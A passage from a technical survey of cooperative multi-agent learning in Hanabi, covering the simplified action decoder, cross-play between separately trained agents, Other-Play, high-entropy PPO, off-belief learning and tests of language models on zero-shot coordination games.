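Exploration therefore damages rare signals most, and these are also the most informative. It can also prevent a convention from forming. Sending a signal helps only if the partner responds to it, but the partner can learn to respond only if the signal reliably accompanies certain cards. Random actions make that association harder to detect.

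Bard and colleagues had trained a Q-learning agent called Rainbow and reduced its exploration rate to zero over the first 1,000 training steps. Hu and Foerster saw this as a way around the problem because it kept the agent's actions readable, though it also ended random exploration. BAD could keep exploring because its players shared their random maps.

### Showing teammates the greedy action

A SAD agent selects two actions on each turn during training. One is the ordinary exploratory action, which takes effect in the game and which everyone observes. The other is the greedy action. It has no effect on the game, but the teammates receive it as an additional input on the next turn. If they base their inference on the greedy action, the exploration rate disappears from the formula:

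$$P(\tau \mid u^*) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau) = u^*]\,B(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau') = u^*]\,B(\tau')}$$

Suppose the green card is a 4, so the partner's greedy action is to discard, but exploration makes the partner repeat the red hint. A player who saw only the hint would be 98% sure that the card was a 2. A player who also sees that the partner would have discarded can rule out the 2. The player still needs to observe the hint, because it used an information token and the partner kept the card it would have discarded.

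The agents can share this extra information during training because researchers control all of them. After training, the exploration rate is zero, so the action everyone sees is the greedy one. The network receives that action in place of the extra input, so the agents don't need a hidden channel when they play. For games where players cannot see one another's actions directly, Hu and Foerster suggest training a separate model to recover the action from its effects.

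This solves only part of the problem BAD addressed. BAD's players jointly try out whole maps from hands to actions, so they already know how to read a new signal when they test it. SAD makes signals clearer once the agents' greedy actions contain them, but it still explores one action at a time. Hu and Foerster acknowledge that SAD does not explicitly explore the space of possible conventions, and suggest this is one reason it scores below the hat codes with three to five players.

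### The learning set-up

SAD uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each available action. Training adjusts each estimate towards the reward the agent receives plus its highest estimate for the following turn. Because the right action in Hanabi depends on earlier turns, the estimates come from an LSTM that processes the whole history. The agent also receives the V0 belief as an input. This is an explicit belief about the cards, but it contains only grounded information, so the LSTM has to infer anything further from the partner's choices.

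Hu and Foerster compared SAD with two simpler versions. In independent Q-learning, each player treats its teammates as part of the environment, so their exploratory mistakes distort its estimates of its own actions. A value decomposition network, or VDN, learns one value for the whole team as a sum of contributions from the players:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_a Q^a(\tau^a, u^a)$$

Here $\tau^a$ is what player $a$ has observed and done, and $u^a$ is that player's action. The sum is highest when every term is highest, so players can still choose their actions separately. SAD is this VDN agent with the greedy action as an additional input.

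In a further version, the network learns an auxiliary task alongside its action values, which is to predict whether each card in its own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. Training adds the average prediction error per card to the Q-learning error, which encourages the network to retain information that helps identify its cards. Hu and Foerster intended this to help agents decode the greedy action.

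All the players in a game use the same network weights. Each player has its own observations and memory, but it interprets and chooses actions the same way its partner does.

### Scores with and without the greedy action

Hu and Foerster first tried the greedy-action input in the toy game from the BAD experiments. It raised the average score of independent Q-learning from about 9.5 to 9.97 out of 10 over 100 runs, so agents with no explicit belief could get almost all the possible benefit of communication.

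For Hanabi, they trained each version 13 times for each number of players and tested each final agent on 100,000 games. The strict scores below are for the best run of each version and for the best earlier learning agents. ACHA is a recurrent agent that Bard and colleagues trained in populations.

| Agent | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
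| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| VDN | 23.96 | 23.99 | 23.79 | 21.80 |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.08 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 22.25 |

The lead over BAD is small and partly reflects the scoring rule, because only Hu and Foerster trained their agents for strict scoring. BAD still had the highest share of perfect two-player games, at 58.6% compared with 56.1% for SAD with the auxiliary task. The result shows that an agent can match BAD without its belief calculation and with much less computing. Hu and Foerster ran 6,400 games in parallel on a single machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics cards.

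The averages over all runs are better for judging what each component contributes. The table below gives the change in average score from adding each component to the previous version, with standard errors calculated assuming independent runs. The two-player figure for the auxiliary task is from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which reports 12 new runs of SAD with the task and 12 without it.

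| Added component | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value function | +0.06 ± 0.05 | +0.69 ± 0.12 | +1.04 ± 0.17 | +0.58 ± 0.16 |
| Greedy-action input | +0.04 ± 0.04 | −0.02 ± 0.08 | +0.24 ± 0.22 | +0.88 ± 0.26 |
| Auxiliary task | +0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.13 ± 0.09 | −0.49 ± 0.19 | −0.59 ± 0.24 |

Hu and Foerster say that SAD significantly outperformed the baselines with two, four and five players in average score, share of perfect games, or both. Comparing SAD with VDN isolates the effect of the greedy-action input, and in that comparison only the five-player improvement is clear. With two players, the share of perfect games rose from 45.0% to 47.9%, an increase of less than two standard errors. With three and four players, the joint value function made more difference than the greedy-action input.

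The exploration rates may explain why the two-player effect is so small. Hu and Foerster ran 80 parallel processes with rates that started at 10% and fell steeply from one process to the next. According to their formula, only 12 explored on more than 1% of turns. At a rate of 1%, a signal for a case with a prior probability of 1% is still 95% reliable, so in most training games exploration caused little blurring for the method to remove. In five-player games, each player must interpret four teammates' actions between turns, so small errors may accumulate, but the experiments do not test this.

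The auxiliary task helped only with two players. In five-player games, it made results more consistent between runs and sometimes raised scores during training, but final scores were lower. Hu and Foerster did not determine why. Scores with three to five players were still rising after 72 hours of training, so some of these differences could change with more time. But if the agents were limited mainly by poor knowledge of their own cards, practice at predicting those cards should help larger teams too.

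Later agents reached similar scores without shared greedy actions or an auxiliary task. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. In their main version, a second network that judges positions during training can see every card, but the network that chooses actions cannot. These agents averaged 23.89 points with two players and 23.04 with five, compared with 23.87 and 22.06 for SAD, although Yu and colleagues had as few as three runs in some settings. Their agents also explored by acting randomly, so sharing greedy actions is one way to deal with exploration noise, but strong play does not require it.

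An explicit belief can still improve an agent that was trained without one. According to *Learned Belief Search* (2021), the best self-play results at the time came from SPARTA, a search method, with SAD as its starting policy. SPARTA samples possible hands from a calculated belief and tries each available action, assuming the players will follow the original policy afterwards. *Learned Belief Search* does not give the size of the gain for SAD, but in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), another Q-learning agent's average two-player score rose from 24.23 to 24.57 when one player used SPARTA. Some of this gain comes from looking ahead, so it doesn't measure how much was missing from the agent's implicit belief.

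### Where the method falls short in small games

Exact solutions to small games make it easier to see what SAD fails to find. Q-learning on the exact public belief solved all six games in the Tiny Hanabi Suite. Sokota and colleagues found that SAD and VDN each solved four, and independent Q-learning solved three. They used tables of values instead of neural networks, so these results reflect SAD's sharing of greedy actions, not its memory.

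They also tested the methods on Trade Comm, a game in which two players each privately receive one of 12 items. Each player in turn sends one of 12 messages, and then both privately request a trade. They get 1 point if each asks to exchange their own item for the one the other holds, and nothing otherwise. With 12 messages for 12 items, the players can succeed every time by giving each item its own message. If they do not coordinate, they can succeed on average at most once in 144 games.

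SAD did much better than 1 in 144 but did not find a perfect code in any of its 32 runs, even though each run had 24 hours and up to 100 million games. CAPI, a method that Sokota and colleagues built on the public belief, found one in 30 of 32 runs, after 2,000 games in each. In a simplified form of bridge, SAD did not find the best policy in any of 32 runs, while CAPI found it in 18. However, CAPI cannot scale to full Hanabi because it would have to consider too many possible combinations of private information.

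Trade Comm shows the effect of exploring one action at a time. Suppose two items share a message. To separate them, the first player has to start using a different message for one item, and the second player has to start interpreting that message differently. If only one of them changes, the score may not improve and may even fall. The greedy-action input lets the second player see what the first intended to send, but it does not make both players try the new code together. SAD can therefore learn signals that work and keep using them even when better ones exist.

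### What an implicit belief contains

SAD also learns arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an agent that hints one particular colour to get its partner to discard their first card. The partner could follow this convention without estimating what that card is, because the network may have linked the hint directly to the discard, which would give the same score.

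The auxiliary task provides somewhat better evidence of a belief. If a network can use the history of the game to predict which of its cards are playable more accurately than the hints alone allow, its memory must contain information about those cards. This amounts to a coarse card belief, since it sorts the cards into three groups rather than all 25 combinations of colour and rank. Hu and Foerster did not expect their networks to recover exact beliefs.

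Such a belief is specific to the teammates the agent trained with. BAD's update takes the partner's policy as a separate input, which a researcher could in principle replace. In SAD, the network's weights combine the rules of Hanabi with the partner's habits, so a researcher cannot replace one without retraining the other. The correct answers in the auxiliary task come from games with the same partner, so the network learns how likely a card is to be playable when that partner gives a certain hint.

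A network trained with a partner who follows the 90-and-10 rule from the green-card example would therefore keep its 72% estimate with a partner who reverses the rates. The training games contain no such partner, so learning to detect one would not improve the network's training score. When SAD agents play with partners from other training runs, their average score falls to about 2.5.

Sharing the greedy action also removes a small reason for doubt. A player trained with 10% exploration has to allow for random hints, so if it calculated exactly what the red hint implied, it would assign a probability of about 0.5% to the green card being a 4. If the player also receives the greedy action as input, that probability is zero. The difference is too small to explain SAD's failures with other partners, since both players would be almost certain that the card was a 2. But neither player has learned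 that a surprising hint might come from someone with a different convention.

The auxiliary task also does not test for a partner belief, because each player predicts facts about its own cards, not what its partner believes about the partner's cards. When a player wrongly gives its green 4 a 72% chance of being playable, the hinting player never has to predict that estimate. Researchers later trained separate belief models for Hanabi agents, but predicting a player's hidden cards, however accurately, does not test for a partner belief either.

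Hu and Foerster begin with an example of theory of mind in which a driver sees a truck slow down before an intersection and infers that there is probably an obstacle ahead. The driver might infer this by considering what the trucker can see. But a driver who had often found obstacles in front of slowing trucks could make the same inference without thinking about the trucker.

SAD is trained with Q-learning, which rewards accurate estimates of the score whether the network reaches them by representing what the partner will believe after a hint or by learning which hints have worked with this partner.

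## Pairing agents that were trained separately

In self-play, each player has learned to read whatever signals the other uses. Cross-play removes that advantage by pairing agents that were trained separately, so the score should drop if the agents depend on signals that only their training partners understand.

How far scores drop when separately trained agents play together depends heavily on the details of training. In 2020, the average score of agents trained with the simplified action decoder (SAD) fell by about 90% when their partners came from another training run. By 2025, researchers had nearly eliminated the drop for a standard learning method by raising a single setting, even though its agents have no explicit beliefs about cards or partners.

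### The cross-play matrix

Researchers usually collect the scores in a matrix. Let $\pi_j^1$ and $\pi_j^2$ be the two players from run $j$, and let $J$ be the average score of a pair. With $S$ runs, the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $J(\pi_j^1, \pi_k^2)$, the score when the first player comes from run $j$ and the second from run $k$. The diagonal entries are self-play scores and all the others are cross-play scores, which gives two averages:

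$$\overline{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} J(\pi_j^1, \pi_j^2), \qquad \overline{\text{XP}} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} J(\pi_j^1, \pi_k^2)$$

The gap between them is what the agents lose, on average, with a stranger who learned by the same method.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is impressive only if both averages are high. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents by k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns the best response to an agent one level below it. These agents averaged 16.97 points in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, so they did as well with separately trained partners as with their own, but neither average was very high.

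The entries in the matrix also share runs. With 12 runs there are 132 cross-play entries, and each run contributes to 22 of them, so one odd run affects a sixth of the entries being averaged. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that the usual standard errors wrongly treat these entries as independent. They recommend training enough runs to use each one in only one pairing, which takes a lot of compute.

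### One light, two meanings

Hu and colleagues designed a small game in which the effect is easy to see. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on, leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or lose 5 points by removing a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Bob then either guesses the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or gives up for 0.5 points.

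The light costs nothing, so the best a pair can do is agree on a code. Two codes work equally well:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | +10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | +10 |

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then paired every Alice with every Bob. About half of the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10, which gave the matrix of scores a checkerboard pattern. A Bob with the wrong code guesses wrong every time, so he does much worse than if he ignored the light and guessed at random, which would average 0.

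Alice can avoid the risk by removing the barrier. Any competent Bob will then name the pet, and the team scores 10 − 5 = 5. If Alice thinks Bob will certainly guess, and will interpret the light as she intends with probability $q$, her expected score from signalling is $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$. This is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 75%. For a Bob from another training run, $q$ is about 50%.

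Self-play gives Alice no reason to estimate $q$, because the Bob she trains with learns to read the light correctly every time. Bob's belief about the pet is also correct when the Alice he trained with is signalling. The −10 scores therefore come from a wrong assumption about the partner's policy. Off-belief learning, which limits what agents infer from actions, does learn to remove the barrier.

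### How SAD agents misread one another

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports the same failure in Hanabi. Its experiments used 12 SAD agents, three for each of four network designs, and each pairing played 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

To find out why, the researchers recorded how often each action followed each hint in 1,000 self-play games, for both the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and its worst partner. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, while the other had learned to respond to that hint by playing its second card. When the two were paired, a hint meant to prompt a safe discard could therefore lead to a misplay that lost the team a life.

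These frequencies are averages over all the situations in a game. They show what an agent usually does after a hint, but not what it infers about its cards from the hint.

The size of the drop also depends on the training set-up. Adding an auxiliary task, in which SAD agents learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, raised their average cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* suggests that the task encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions, though the experiments do not test this explanation. One published SAD agent, chosen for its good cross-play, averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

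### Training with relabelled partners

The goal of zero-shot coordination is for separately trained agents to cooperate well the first time they play together, when their designers have agreed only on the training algorithm. Other-Play was the first algorithm proposed for it. It relies on symmetries, which are relabellings that leave a game unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. A convention breaks a symmetry if it depends on the labels, as in "red means play your newest card". Separate training runs may break the same symmetry in different ways.

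Other-Play trains an agent to score well with a partner who has the same policy under a random relabelling:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. Forkel and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two players each choose an action at the same time and both receive the payoff:

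| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player chooses B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player chooses C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping A and B does not change the game. Self-play ends with both players choosing A or both choosing B, for 2 points. Players from different runs then get 2 points about half the time and −2 the other half, which averages 0. Other-Play accounts for this during training by swapping the partner's A and B labels half the time. A policy of always choosing A is therefore worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Always choosing C is worth 1 with or without the swap, so Other-Play learns C.

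Other-Play works between separately trained agents because both designers have chosen it. In the lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players get a reward only if they pick the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one the players can tell apart from the rest. An ordinary self-play agent never picks it, so an Other-Play agent paired with one gets nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that an agent trained to suit a population of self-play agents would instead pick at random among the 1-point levers. The Other-Play agent's choice depends on what kind of partner its designers expected, even though the agent need not represent that partner.

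The five colours in Hanabi can be rearranged in 120 ways. During training, each player sees the colours through its own random rearrangement, which changes from game to game. A hint that one player gives as red may appear to the other as white, so the Bayesian action decoder's convention of using red and yellow hints to mean "play your newest card" could not work.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* compares four versions of SAD, with 12 runs of each:

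| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores with almost no loss in self-play. Hu and colleagues later combined Other-Play with the auxiliary task again, using a different network and five runs, and their agents scored 24.14 points in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play.

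### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-Play needs a list of the symmetries before training starts. This list is easy to supply for the colours in Hanabi but may be hard to supply for problems where the symmetries are less clear. Other-Play also does not remove conventions that treat symmetric options alike. Among the SAD agents trained with Other-Play, the one that cooperated worst with the others used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention stays the same when the colours are rearranged, but a new partner could not guess it.

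Other-Play also allows codes based on rank, since ranks are not interchangeable and a 1 has to be played before a 2. Hu and colleagues found that their Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to ask a partner to play a card. They also trained an agent to use colour hints instead, by giving it extra reward for them early in training. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with another rank-hinting Other-Play agent but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting agent. Their good cross-play scores therefore depend partly on a shared habit of using rank hints, although the Other-Play objective does not favour rank over colour.

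Treutlein and colleagues showed that this kind of ambiguity is a problem in principle. They defined a label-free coordination game, in which each designer trains agents on a copy of the same problem with its own random labels, and the agents then play together on the original problem. The goal is to find the algorithm that gives the highest expected score if every designer uses it. Other-Play was supposed to be that algorithm, but the informal proof assumed that only one policy maximises its objective.

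The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The levers have no labels, so the players have to choose at random in the first round. If their choices match, they can both repeat them or both switch, and either plan guarantees a match in the second round. If their choices differ, they have to choose at random again. Both plans therefore average half a point, and Other-Play does not favor either. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to minus half a point.

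Treutlein and colleagues fixed Other-Play by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one rated highest by a shared function. The researchers used a neural network with fixed random weights as this function. They proved that this version is optimal for the label-free problem, and in two small games it came close to the best possible cross-play score. But the ratings are themselves an arbitrary convention, shared by the designers instead of the players. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the label-free problem doesn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. They suggest that a preference for repeating what has just worked might be a fair way to choose in the lever game, since people could arrive at it independently.

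Even a good tie-breaking rule may have no sensible policy to choose from. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in a later round. Other-Play uses this irrelevant difference to decide which player should change levers after a mismatch, and every policy that is optimal under its objective does something similar. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, even though this scores lower. They also suggest that ties may explain much of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play but without the auxiliary task.

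Later work removed the need to list the symmetries by hand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses a broader set of transformations, which must preserve a policy's expected score but need not be simple relabellings. Agents trained on 11 learned transformations averaged 23.59 points when randomly transformed copies of the same agent played together, and 23.34 after one more transformation. The learned transformations therefore preserve the score only approximately. Forkel and colleagues also say the method may miss some of a game's true symmetries.

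### Agreement through randomness

Forkel and colleagues got separate runs to agree without giving the agents any symmetries at all. They used independent PPO, the standard policy-gradient method from the earlier Hanabi experiments, with each player learning from its own observations. PPO usually includes a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, each update follows the direction

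$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\, \text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\Big]$$

where $\text{Ent}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities after the history $\tau_t$.

The game with actions A, B and C shows why this helps. Suppose a player chooses A and B with probability $p$ each, and C otherwise. If the partner chooses A, its expected gain from matching the player's A is cancelled by its expected loss when the player chooses B. A is therefore worth $2p - 2p + (1 - 2p) = 1 - 2p$ to the partner, as is B, while C is worth 1. But if the player chooses A slightly more often than B, A becomes more valuable to the partner, who starts to choose it more often too. In ordinary training this feedback can continue until both always choose A. A strong entropy bonus keeps pulling the probabilities of A and B back together, so C remains the best choice. In this game, runs stopped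 breaking the symmetry once $\alpha$ passed a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Any cooperative game of this type has a finite threshold for $\alpha$ above which the update has only one resting point. The policy at that point treats symmetric options alike, and training reaches it from any starting point. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

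The first version of the theorem also covered noisy updates of the size used in real training. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim in an erratum, although they still expect it to be true. The theorem therefore does not cover Hanabi agents, whose neural networks learn from samples.

It also depends on how the bonus enters the update. The version above doesn't reward an agent for steering the game towards situations where it can act more randomly, but some methods do. If choosing A together or B together led to an extra round with ten meaningless options, those methods would give players an incentive to break the symmetry, and a larger bonus would strengthen it.

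A policy with so much entropy plays badly because, by design, it often takes inferior actions. Forkel and colleagues therefore made the agents always take their most probable action after training. The agents still treat symmetric options equally, and in many games this change recovers most of the lost score.

### When a random partner is too unreliable

High entropy does not always lead to a good policy. Forkel and colleagues showed this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which removing the barrier loses either 3 or 8 points and either player can end the game for a reward of 1 point. When the penalty is 3, the best policy that treats the pets alike removes the barrier and scores 7, and training with high entropy found it.

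Removing the barrier is still the best such policy at a cost of 8, but it scores only 2. For Alice, it beats ending the game only if more than 95% of Bob's guesses are correct, compared with 70% at the lower cost. A high-entropy Bob is too erratic to reach that accuracy, so Alice learned to end the game for 1 point. With less entropy, the agents went back to using the light as a private code. No entropy setting led Alice to learn to remove the barrier. Ending the game made sense with the Bob she trained with, but after training, Bob would have named the pet correctly every time if she had removed the barrier.

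The same problem can occur in a simple game where two players get 3 points if they both choose A or both choose B, 2 points if they both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. High entropy makes A and B look better than C. The trained agents then choose between A and B at random and average 1.5 points, although they would get 2 if they both chose C.

Hanabi turned out to be more favourable. Forkel and colleagues trained four runs for each setting with up to four players, and five runs for the higher setting with five players:

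| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. The result beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from a specialised method. Forkel and colleagues had picked 0.05 because it did well in an earlier search, so they trained new runs to check that the result was not due to chance. The standard error of the cross-play score at 0.01 is almost 2 points, which is far too small to explain the 9-point gain.

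Networks without memory needed much more entropy before separate runs agreed. Forkel and colleagues think that because these networks see only the latest observation, they have to put more meaning into each signal and so depend on more specialised conventions. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents hardly learned to play.

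### What agreement between runs can show

The high-entropy agents score 24.45 points with a separately trained partner, even though their training method does not require them to represent what a teammate believes. Unlike the Bayesian action decoder, they do not calculate a public belief. They do not see a partner's intended action during training, as SAD agents do, and they are not trained to predict cards as an auxiliary task, though their networks may well store information about hidden cards.

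A score of 24.45 almost certainly requires agents to read more into an action than the rules guarantee, so their agreement does not mean that they rely on grounded information. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained to ignore the reasons behind a partner's actions average about 21 points. The simplest explanation is that each run learns nearly the same conventions, so an unfamiliar partner gives and reads hints much as the training partner did.

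Some of these conventions could still be arbitrary in Lewis's sense, since the low-entropy runs found different ones that work just as well within a pair, scoring 24.51 points. High entropy affects which conventions a run learns, and if every run learns the same ones, cross-play scores won't reveal that they are arbitrary. A good cross-play score can therefore come from arbitrary conventions that the agents happen to share as easily as from shared understanding.

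A better test would use partners whose conventions come from a different source. Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different entropy coefficients and found them almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and close together, but these agents still learned by the same method. Forkel and colleagues report no games with people or with human proxies, which are agents trained on records of human games. Good cross-play does not guarantee success with such partners. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another but only 8.55 with an imitation of human players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers human proxies with fixed behaviour as test partners, so the high-entropy agents could be tested with them.

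Ordinary cross-play is also a poor test of whether an agent can learn from a stranger over several games. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) studies this ability, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* cites it as showing that current zero-shot coordination algorithms struggle to adapt to new partners. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* also describes a 2022 method that comes closer to explicit partner modelling. The agent estimates which of a fixed set of previously trained strategies its partner is probably using, then chooses its own strategy accordingly. This estimate is a belief about the partner's policy, which agents in most cross-play experiments have no reason to form.

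### Different programs for the same algorithm

Cross-play between seeds has another weakness as a test of zero-shot coordination. In most experiments, every run uses the same code, so the agents might agree because of some detail that independent designers would not share. Treutlein and colleagues proposed letting designers share the general idea of an algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

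Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this for Other-Play in Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They built 22 versions of the algorithm on top of independent PPO, varying details such as network type, initial weights, learning-rate schedule and entropy coefficient, and trained eight runs of each. They discarded 11 versions that scored below 5 points in self-play, since agents that cannot play would show little about coordination.

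Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). In this setting, then, testing several seeds of one program gives a fair idea of how separate programs would score together.

The result may not carry over to Hanabi, where the entropy coefficient alone can change the cross-play score of independent PPO by 9 points. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one base method and one algorithm for zero-shot coordination, because each run took up to nine hours. One team also wrote all the versions, but independent teams might interpret a published description differently, which is harder to imitate by changing settings.

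### Language models that have never trained together

Language-model agents allow a different kind of test because they can play a new game from a written description, without training on it, and can write out their reasoning about a partner. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the cat-and-dog game with its original payoffs. They told each model that it would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high cross-play score. Many pairs averaged well below the 5 points that removing the barrier would have guaranteed.

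In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was better than the other, then picked "on" for cat as the usual choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" naturally means dog and did not consider giving up for half a point. Both models wrote about what the other player would probably think, but neither had a good reason to be as confident as it was. Alice needed to be more than 75% sure of how Bob would read "on", and nothing in the game supported that much confidence.

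Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Some models, playing Alice, switched the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played both roles correctly, removing the barrier as Alice and giving up as Bob when they saw only a light. Newer and more capable models did not reliably do better. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

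If a model had a stable idea of which code is natural, telling it that its partner was an identical copy should have made signalling safer. GPT-5.2 became more willing to signal, and the share of cases in which it removed the barrier fell from about 75% to about 5%. But it then switched the light on for both pets. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but they had none.

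Wording also affected the results. GPT models removed the barrier more often when the options were a red and a blue light, although the payoffs were the same. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write a program for both players, many programs matched the pets to the signals by a supposed alphabetical order. Cat went with "on" if the model put "on" before "off", but with "off" if it treated off and on as 0 and 1. The order of the pets is reversed in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

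In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures also came from conventions that only one player assumed. The model receiving a hint often assumed it followed a convention known among human players, that every hinted card will eventually be played, when the model giving the hint had not followed it. This is the same misreading as in the green-card example, but the convention came from human writing about the game instead of self-play.

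Hayler and colleagues caution that the cat-and-dog failures could reflect weak reasoning about a partner's beliefs or a failure to notice that no convention exists. A short instruction prevented these failures. It told the models to reject any plan that relied on a signal with an equally good alternative, or on roles that the players could just as well swap, and the models then consistently removed the barrier. The instruction also reduced the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six of nine games and of GPT-5.2 in five. However, in games where the players could establish a convention during play, it made the models keep to the safe option and never try to establish one.

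## Off-belief learning: controlling what an agent infers from actions

Raising the entropy bonus can make separate training runs agree, but it doesn't let designers choose what the runs agree on. Off-belief learning (OBL) gives designers more control. Hu and colleagues train an agent to interpret every past action as if a fixed policy had chosen it. If that policy acts at random, past actions reveal almost nothing beyond grounded information, and the agent learns to play without conventions. The trained agent can then serve as the fixed policy for the next agent, and each repetition adds one layer of inference.

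### One policy for the past, another for the future

In self-play, an agent in effect assumes that its partner has followed the trained policy so far and will go on following it. OBL splits this assumption in two. The agent interprets past actions as the choices of a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, but expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, from now on. The value of a position is then

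$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\,\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has observed, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ is the player's belief about the full course of the game, $\tau$, if $\pi_0$ made all the past actions. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average score that players following $\pi_1$ would still get from there. Hu and colleagues call the value counterfactual, since $\pi_0$ usually did not produce the history. $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$ is the same quantity for a player who takes action $a$ first, and the new policy favours actions for which it is high:

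$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly it favours them. When $T$ is close to zero, the player almost always takes the best action.

In the green-card example, the choice of $\pi_0$ determines how a player reads the hint. The player's estimate of the chance that the card is playable stays at 22% if $\pi_0$ is random, whatever the partner meant, but rises to 72% if $\pi_0$ follows the 90-and-10 rule.

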